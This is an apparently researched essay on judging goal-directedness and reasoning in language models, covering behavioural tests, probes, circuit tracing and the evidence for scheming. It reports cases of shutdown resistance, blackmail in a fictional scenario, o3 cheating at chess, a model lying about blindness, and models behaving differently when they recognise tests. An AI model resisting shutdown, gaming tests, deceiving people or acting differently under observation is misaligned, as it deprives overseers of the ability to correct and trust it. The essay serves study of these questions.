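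Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine two mice that can watch each other. If one moves away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and game-theoretic methods for analysing this quickly become too slow as the number of choices grows. Researchers could replace one mouse with a robot that follows a fixed rule, which would make the other mouse measurable again. That would show how the mouse treats the robot, but perhaps not how it treats another mouse. This is a serious limitation for AI agents that work with people and with one another.

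Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that these scores describe how well a model of behaviour fits a system, not a property of the system itself. But as with other frame-dependent measurements, a score can be objective once researchers have stated the goal, the options and the environment. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures may be useful in suitable settings if researchers make their assumptions clear.

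### What behaviour can reveal in principle

Even a perfect record of an agent's behaviour may not be enough to predict what it will do in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves this for an idealised agent that always chooses what it expects to work best and has accurate beliefs about what each choice does in the environment where we observe it.

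In their example, an AI chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. Its results also depend on the patient's blood pressure. Now suppose that doctors want to use the AI for patients whose blood pressure is controlled by another drug. Here are two sets of beliefs that the AI might have about the chance of a good result:

| Patients | Treatment | First set of beliefs | Second set of beliefs |
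|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A | 40% | 40% |
| Ordinary | B | 60% | 60% |
| On the other drug | A | 20% | 80% |
| On the other drug | B | 80% | 40% |

With either set of beliefs, the AI will give ordinary patients B. The two sets also agree on how often each treatment works at each natural level of blood pressure, so we could not work out which set the AI has from any amount of data on ordinary patients. But for patients on the other drug, the AI would choose B if it had the first set and A if it had the second.

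Behaviour still narrows the possibilities. In this example, it shows that the AI can't expect B to be more than 40 percentage points worse than A for the new patients. In other cases it rules out a choice completely, especially if the new conditions were already common in the old environment. Observing the AI in several environments narrows the possibilities further. But if the AI knows that something has changed but not how, observers can't rule anything out.

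These results assume that we know what the AI is trying to maximise. If its real goal might have nothing to do with the one we observe, we can't infer anything from its past behaviour about its choices under new conditions. If the two goals are closely related, we can still draw weaker conclusions. For example, if there is at least a 90% chance that the AI's own standard indicates good health whenever a medical test does, the limit on how much worse B could seem widens from 40 points to 64.

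The proof by Bellot and colleagues explains why observers might want to look for beliefs and goals inside a system as well as in its behaviour. It doesn't show that we can never predict agents, and real observers often know more than Bellot and colleagues assume.

### Looking for goals inside a network

Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera tried to measure goal-directedness in 2024. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, Xu and Rivera trained a classifier on the internal activity of models that had learned from either "sparse" or "dense" training signals. They treated a sparse signal, which is concentrated on a few outcomes, as a mark of goal-directedness, so the classifier could be used to judge from a model's internal activity whether it was goal-directed.

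This method doesn't need an exact definition of every goal, but it assumes that goal-directed systems are alike inside. Rajcic and Søgaard object that different systems could pursue the same goal in quite different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. A classifier could not tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. This is only weak evidence against Xu and Rivera, who used activity instead of weights. Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a goal may lie partly outside the system. A mouse may search for something yellow and find cheese without having any idea of cheese.

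Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined both kinds of evidence. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as it moved through mazes one step at a time. At each step, the model received the whole maze as text and instructions to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The mazes were 7 to 15 squares on each side and ranged from open floors to dense networks of walls.

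The model chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time in the smallest mazes and 78.7% in the largest. Its accuracy also fell from 100% on open floors to 66.6% in the densest mazes. Arghal and colleagues also reflected, rotated or transposed each maze, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes don't make a maze harder, and none had a statistically significant effect on the model's performance. This is good evidence that the goal's position guided the model's moves, because a model that had only learned to favour moving right, for example, would have done much worse in a reflected maze.

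They also added keys to some mazes:

| Maze | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way, and the key opens it | 100% | 100% |
| There is a key but no door | 98.9% | 17.0% |
| Two routes are equally short, and one has a useless key | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two routes, without a key | 75.5% | – |

The model had no trouble getting a key it needed, but it also collected a useless key in 17% of runs. In those mazes, 75% of its bad moves were towards the key. Psychologists distinguish habits from goal-directed actions partly by whether the behaviour stops when its result loses value. By that standard, picking up the useless key looks more like a habit.

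Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games. The prompt may also have contributed. Even for mazes that had no door, it included an instruction, labelled "Important", that the model must pick up the key before it could open the door. Removing that instruction would help show which explanation is right.

### Maps and plans

A model can pursue its goal and still make a bad move if it is wrong about where things are. To find out how GPT-OSS-20B represented the locations of things, Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small models that read information from a network's internal activity. Using the activity just before GPT-OSS-20B began its written reasoning, a probe classified each square as containing GPT-OSS-20B, the goal, a wall or open floor.

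The best probe classified roughly 70% of squares correctly. In mazes with 11 squares on each side, its accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a simpler, linear probe. The better probe found 83% to 99% of goals, depending on the size of the maze, but it also marked several neighbouring squares as the goal. The square it rated most likely to be the goal was on average less than two squares from the real one, even in the largest mazes. It was worse at finding walls. The model's activity therefore seems to contain a rough map of where the model and the goal are.

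Arghal and colleagues then compared the model's moves with the maps the probe produced. On average, 82.5% of moves were the best available on these maps. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 57.9% were correct on the probe's map, so the researchers suggest that many errors came from a poor map rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

The reverse was also common, which weakens this evidence. Depending on the maze's size, 61% to 87% of the moves that were mistakes on the probe's map were correct in the real maze. The model must often have used information that the probe missed. A slightly wrong map will also make some bad moves look correct by chance.

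Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. The improvement isn't surprising, since the model had worked out its move by then. Before the model reasoned, the probe got all of the next five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. But random guessing is too weak a baseline here, because someone who knew that routes often run straight could do better without seeing any plan.

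For sequences of five moves or more, the probe did better with activity from before the reasoning than from after it. The probe's accuracy on the map also fell during reasoning, from 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues think the model starts with a broad picture of the maze and the route, then narrows its focus to its next step.

To test whether the model used this information, they replaced some of its internal activity with activity from a maze in which the model or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing the activity in one layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, but replacing it in all layers at once always did. As a check, they also made 144 replacements that shouldn't have changed the move, and none did. These results show that the information matters somewhere in the network, but not that the model relies on the particular map or plan that the probes found.

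The experiments are good evidence that GPT-OSS-20B pursues the goal it is given in a simple maze, though not single-mindedly. They don't address whether it has goals nobody gave it.

### The evidence for scheming

Many safety researchers worry about "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and researchers collected such stories without asking how often apt combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted his signs, much as people had done with Clever Hans.

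Summerfield and colleagues at AISI think research on scheming has similar faults. They say it relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes results in language that assumes the models have intentions. They stress that they aren't dismissing the risk.

In a well-known story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and falsely claimed to be blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. In a study of models that hide their abilities, the researchers had told the models to give wrong answers, so the results may show only that models follow instructions. In other studies, a model receives conflicting instructions, such as to finish a task at all costs and to shut itself down. Summerfield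 and colleagues point out that a model told to recommend one dessert, but also told that another is better, might waver in the same way without alarming anyone.

Researchers who worry about scheming reasonably reply that a model that blackmails someone even in a contrived story is capable of blackmail, and that a developer needs to know this before giving it access to real email accounts. Summerfield and colleagues compare such a model to an actor playing a gangster, but an AI agent playing that part with a real account would send real threats. The reply supports claims about what models can do, but it doesn't show how often they would do it unprompted or that they have a lasting goal that explains it.

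Some of the evidence is stronger than anecdote. Summerfield and colleagues accept that OpenAI's o3 often cheated at chess, since it tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games. AISI's study of its cybersecurity tests counted how often models cheated unprompted. But a model that cheats to pass a test may be using forbidden means to pursue the goal it was given, without having any goal of its own.

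### How to test an attribution of goals

To show that a system has a particular goal, researchers need situations in which that goal and the other plausible explanations lead to different behaviour. Suppose a model is solving a series of mathematics problems when it receives an instruction to shut down, and it disables the shutdown command. It may be trying to get the problems solved, it may be confused by conflicting instructions, or it may have a goal of staying switched on. Two further tests would help to separate these explanations:

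| Explanation | The instruction comes after the last problem | Another program will solve the remaining problems |
|---|---|---|
| It wants the problems solved | Shuts down | Shuts down |
| Conflicting instructions confuse it | Shuts down | Resists about as often as before |
| It has a goal of staying on | Resists | Resists |

Researchers should write down these predictions in advance, run each test many times with different wording, and check that the model understood and believed what it was told about the other program. A model whose goal was to solve the problems *itself* would behave like the confused model in both tests. Researchers would need another test to distinguish the two, such as a conflict of the same form about desserts.

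If the model kept resisting shutdown across many tasks and prompts, found new ways to do so when researchers blocked the old ones, and did so even when this made its assigned task harder, the best explanation would be that it had a goal of staying on. If the resistance disappeared as soon as researchers removed a phrase such as "at all costs" from the prompt, a better explanation would be that the model was following its instructions. Researchers could strengthen the case for a goal by finding activity inside the network that represents being shut down, changing it, and checking whether the resistance changes as predicted.

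## What can examining a network's internals establish?

Looking for a goal inside a network is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal activity produces its behaviour. Artificial networks are much easier to examine than brains. The computer scientist David Bau told Yascha Mounk, in *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, that neuroscientists may need five years to study a handful of neurons, whereas computer scientists can look at billions of signals in a few minutes. The difficulty is making sense of so much data. Bau divides this problem into finding what information a network contains and finding what information it uses.

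### Reading an Othello board from a network

A well-known 2022 experiment by Kenneth Li, Bau and colleagues addressed both questions. They trained a small network on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which players place discs and turn over their opponent's. The researchers never gave it the rules or a picture of the board, and trained it only to predict the next move in about 20 million games of random legal moves. Afterwards, its top prediction was almost always legal. This was still true when they removed every game that began with one of the four possible first moves from the training data and tested the network on those games, so it could not have been relying on memorised games.

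To find out whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues recorded its internal activity after each move and trained a probe to classify each square as black, white or empty. On new games, the best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified roughly a quarter of squares when the network had random weights, so training had made the board much easier to read from the network's activity.

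The researchers then altered the activity until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, and let the network continue. If the network used this record of the board, its predictions should now match the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors by that standard, compared with 2.68 when the researchers left the activity alone. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

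A simpler, linear probe had failed on about a fifth of squares. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe worked very well if it classified discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing, because the researchers may have trained the probe on the wrong categories.

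These early experiments used a tiny network and a game in which the right answer for every square is known. LLMs write about a world that has no such answer key. But researchers still follow the same steps of finding the information, changing it and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

### Information that a network doesn't use

A probe can read information from a network even if that information plays no part in the network's answers. In the same way, you can often tell from someone's accent where they grew up, but the accent may have no influence on what they decide to say. A powerful probe can also compute the information itself. The list of moves is enough to reconstruct an Othello board, so a good enough probe could reconstruct it even if the network never did. The same doubt applies to the maps that Arghal and colleagues' probes read from a maze-solving model.

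Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an LLM that answered "green" when asked the colour of grass. Two active features (patterns of activity that researchers have matched to concepts) seemed to represent green. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "red", but suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature was connected to later features for writing colours as computer codes. When the researchers asked for the code for green and suppressed that feature, the model gave the code for blue.

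It is hard to tell what a feature does from its label. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.7 rank similar-looking features by how likely each was to change a particular answer. Given examples of text that activated each feature, Opus scored 0.457, where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5. When it could also see which words each feature promoted and which later features it connected to, it scored 0.355, which is better but still poor. The test used only ten groups of features, so these figures are rough.

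### Plans and unspoken steps

A single neuron in a network often seems to respond to several different things. Researchers therefore usually train a second network to describe the first network's activity as a combination of a few features from a very long list, and label each feature by looking at the text that activates it most. One such feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz recount that when researchers raised the feature's activity to ten times its normal maximum, the model generated text identifying itself as the bridge. The feature can therefore affect the model's output, but its effect at such an extreme level is weak evidence of what it normally does.

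Circuit tracing connects features into an account of how a model answered one prompt. Anthropic published the main papers on it in March 2025 on its Transformer Circuits Thread site. Researchers first replace parts of the model with a more readable substitute built from features. They then calculate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and diagram the connections that mattered most. Finally, they change some features in the original model to see whether its answer changes as the diagram predicts. Anthropic used this method to find the two paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59.

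Anthropic also found evidence of planning in its model Haiku. When given a poem whose first line ended in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active before it began the line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they added the concept "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line ending in "green". The model had therefore chosen the last word in advance and written the line to fit it, even though it produces only one word at a time.

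Another experiment examined two-step reasoning. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku activated features for Texas and answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". This change would not be expected if the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The model also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so it seems to have used both a shortcut and a two-step method. But the substitute model leaves out part of the computation, and the researchers said that their diagrams gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

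In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes the Jacobian lens, a way to read some of the steps a model takes without writing them down. The lens estimates how a small change in a layer's activity would affect the probability of each word, now or later in the text, and averages the estimates over a thousand prompts. It then lists the words the layer's current activity would most promote. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. As it copied, the lens showed words about arithmetic, then "nine", then "seven".

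The researchers also used the lens to change what the model said. They told it to think of a sport, and "soccer" appeared in the lens. When they replaced "soccer" with "rugby", the model said it had thought of rugby. They also split the representations of many concepts into a part the lens could read and the rest. The readable part made up only 6% to 7% of the variation. Swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while an equally large change to the rest did so in 5%.

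An ordinary probe might therefore find a concept in the 93% that hardly affects what the model reports. But that 93% may have other uses. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes an experiment in which a change disrupted a model's ability to report that a text was in Spanish and to reason flexibly about that fact, but not its automatic processing of the language. So researchers have to show that a network uses some information and also say what it uses the information for.

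Suppressing the readable part left the model fluent but made complex unspoken reasoning harder for it, which is good evidence that this reasoning depended on what the lens showed. The lens still misses many concepts that don't correspond to a single word or part of a word. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, also report that some positions in the text add so much noise that they corrupt the lens's averages. Their improved version finds intermediate steps more reliably.

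### Several explanations can fit the same network

Even a successful intervention may not rule out other explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had six neurons between its inputs and its output, and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network might compute this as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A".

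The researchers first looked for every circuit, meaning a part of the network that gave all the right answers on its own. Then they looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logical step. These invented numbers show why one neuron can have two interpretations:

| A | B | Neuron's activity | If 0.5 or more counts as "true" | If only 1 counts as "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | False | False |
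| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | True | False |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | True | False |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | True | True |

The neuron computes "A or B" with the lower threshold and "A and B" with the higher one. Later neurons rule out some interpretations, because each step has to follow from the ones before it. But Méloux and colleagues still found 85 circuits, with an average of about 536 interpretations each.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with a possible method and looking for a place in the network where changes had the effects the method predicted. They tried only two methods, and for each one they found places where changes had exactly the predicted effects.

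When Méloux and colleagues widened the layers of their networks from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The median fell when a network had to compute several functions at once, though only up to four functions. LLMs do far more than four things, which might leave fewer possible explanations, but they also have far more neurons. Méloux and colleagues accept that their result may not carry over to LLMs, though they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should explain why.

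Researchers have had a related problem with real models. According to the Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams extracted different features from the same AI, and a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reply in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that there may be no single correct way to divide up a network. Biologists describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to explain.

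This reply works well when the descriptions are compatible. For example, a broad feature for bridges and several narrow ones for particular bridges can both be useful. It works less well for Méloux and colleagues' results, because their explanations are at the same level and contradict each other about which steps the network takes. Any explanation that correctly predicts the effects of changes may be good enough if the aim is only to control a network, but finding out whether the network solves a problem in the intended way requires knowing which explanation is right.

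### Misleading interventions and belief probes

An intervention can also make a network do something it never normally does. Méloux and colleagues mention a dispute about this, in which Aleksandar Makelov and co-authors warned that interventions may activate "dormant pathways".

Suppose a layer's activity consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for French text and −1 for English text, but no later part of the network uses it. The second is always 0, but changing it would change the answer. Researchers searching for a direction that both carries information about the language and affects the answer may settle on a diagonal direction that combines the two numbers. If they take the activity for French text, (1, 0), and replace its position along the diagonal with the one for English text, the activity becomes (0, −1). The answer changes only because the second number is no longer 0, but it looks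 as if the network was using the first.

Defenders of the method replied that the explanation was still useful for predicting and controlling the model. That is a fair reply if the aim is control, but successful control doesn't show what the model does when nobody intervenes. Researchers can investigate that by checking whether the altered activity resembles activity on ordinary inputs, and whether the explanation predicts the model's answers to new questions.

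Probes for beliefs have a different weakness. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested probes meant to detect whether a model takes a statement to be true. Probes trained on statements without "not" did badly on statements that contained it. A probe that had only learned to detect whether two things go together would fail in this way, because it would classify both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true.

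Levinstein and Herrmann also examined a method that doesn't require anyone to label statements as true or false. It looks for a property that a statement and its negation never share. Truth is such a property, but so is being what most people would say. The two differ for common misconceptions, which are the cases where we would want to know what the model believes. Training a probe on sentences with "not" would fix its failures on those sentences, but it might still fail on other kinds of sentence that nobody had tried. Levinstein and Herrmann left open whether LLMs have beliefs. They thought that keeping track of the truth might help a model predict text, and that whether any model does so is an empirical question.

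### From a mechanism to reasoning or a goal

Even with a complete and correct account of how Haiku got from Dallas to Austin, researchers would need a definition of reasoning to say whether the model had reasoned. If reasoning is reaching a conclusion through an intermediate step that affects it, the experiment is good evidence of reasoning. If it also requires noticing when a step is wrong, or using the same method on unfamiliar subjects, the experiment doesn't show whether Haiku reasoned. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence leaves out internal workings, so under that definition no discovery of this kind could change how intelligent a system is.

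Researchers need an account of understanding, such as the one Beckmann and Queloz propose, to judge whether a mechanism they find is evidence of understanding. Borsboom and colleagues require that the ability a test measures cause the test's scores. Evidence from inside a network might show this, but Freiesleben points out that researchers have mostly isolated narrow things, such as facts about Paris or a method of addition, and not broad abilities such as reasoning. The newer work on unspoken steps narrows this gap, because the same readable part of a network's activity seems to support many kinds of task, but it doesn't measure how well a model reasons in general.

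Goals are harder to identify than steps in a calculation. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* examined features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant learns that it faces shutdown and that the person responsible is having an affair. Haiku normally recognised the scenario as a test and refused to take part. Strengthening one of the features made it resort to blackmail. The other features tested had no effect, and seemed to be for discussing desperation rather than acting on it.

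This shows that strengthening something in the network can produce blackmail, but not that the model has a goal of survival when nobody interferes. Better evidence of a goal would be a representation of an outcome that stays active across different tasks, and that the network uses to compare actions by whether they would bring that outcome about. A thermostat meets part of this description, since its setting represents a temperature and affects what it does, but it never compares actions. Researchers still have to decide how much more than a thermostat a system must do before they call its representation a goal.

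Williams and colleagues add that internal and behavioural evidence complement each other. Researchers learn what a component does by changing it and observing the effect on the network's behaviour. They can also use the network's unusual mistakes to decide which mechanisms to look for.

### Where the field stands

In a November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues describe a gap between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it, and warn that the gap may widen as models grow. They say that researchers must be careful about what they infer from the presence of information in a network, and that it is unclear whether current methods can deal with the most serious failures that behavioural tests miss, such as deception.

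Nick Cammarata makes the most optimistic case in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), arguing that the best-known examples of neurons that mix unrelated concepts were errors. Many researchers had thought that networks mix concepts this way because they have too few neurons, and that the concepts must be untangled before anything can be studied. In an older image model, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data.

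Cammarata also thinks that many neurons that seem to do unrelated jobs have grown in understandable ways. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata's recent figure for Qwen3-32B is roughly 90%, but Mowshowitz points out that the two results are not directly comparable.

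If Cammarata is right, researchers can study a network directly, without a substitute that leaves things out. That would remove one of the main weaknesses of circuit tracing. The problem that Méloux and colleagues found would remain, because a neuron can respond in a clear pattern and still have two interpretations. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and it is worth testing on whole computations as well as single neurons.

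Two leading interpretability teams have become less ambitious. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from fully reverse-engineering networks to solving practical problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team has found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, and now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason for this focus is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so people can learn less from what models do write down.

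Lindsey reports more success with translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitors for its models, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one method, in which one copy of a model describes some activity in words and another copy tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is accurate.

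During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. However, the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, and it doesn't penalize a false detail unless that detail makes the reconstruction less accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods.

Most outsiders can't repeat such checks. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, note that outside researchers can't closely inspect the internals of the latest models, and that studies of last year's open models may not apply to this year's. Trying the Jacobian lens on an open-weight model is a good test of the method, but to check what Anthropic says it found inside Claude, independent researchers would need the company to give them access to the model's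 internal activity.

### When internal evidence should overturn a behavioural verdict

Intervening on a model's internals has changed the result of at least one behavioural test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers weakened the internal activity that represented being tested, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. The original score of 0% was therefore poor evidence of how the model would behave when it didn't suspect a test.

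The 8% isn't an exact measure of ordinary behaviour either, because the researchers only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested and may have disturbed other things. Researchers running such an experiment should also make changes of the same size to unrelated activity. If those changes caused just as much misbehaviour, the experiment would provide little evidence about the effect of that awareness.

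A similar experiment could overturn the verdict that a model reasons. Suppose a model gets 95% on multiple-choice logic problems, and researchers suspect that it just picks the longest answer. They find a feature for length using a separate set of problems, and predict what will happen if they suppress it:

| Change | If the model relies on length | If it reasons from the premises |
|---|---|---|
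| Suppress the feature for length | Score falls close to guessing | Score hardly changes |
| Suppress features for the premises | Score hardly changes | Score falls close to guessing |
| Leave the model alone, but make a wrong answer the longest | Chooses the wrong answer | Chooses the right answer |

If all three results matched the middle column, we should stop treating the 95% as evidence of reasoning on these problems. The last test matters most because it doesn't interfere with the network, so a dormant pathway can't explain its result. If the results were mixed, the model might be using both methods, as Haiku seems to have done with Dallas and Austin.

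Internal evidence can also show that a model has an ability it failed to display in a test. If a model gives the wrong answer, but the right one appears in its activity, affects later steps, and reaches the output once researchers suppress an unrelated tendency, then the model was able to solve the problem. Reading the right answer with a probe wouldn't be enough, since the probe itself might have computed it. If researchers look for reasoning or a goal inside a network and find nothing, they should keep the conclusion drawn from its behaviour until they have shown that their method can find such things in networks known to have them.
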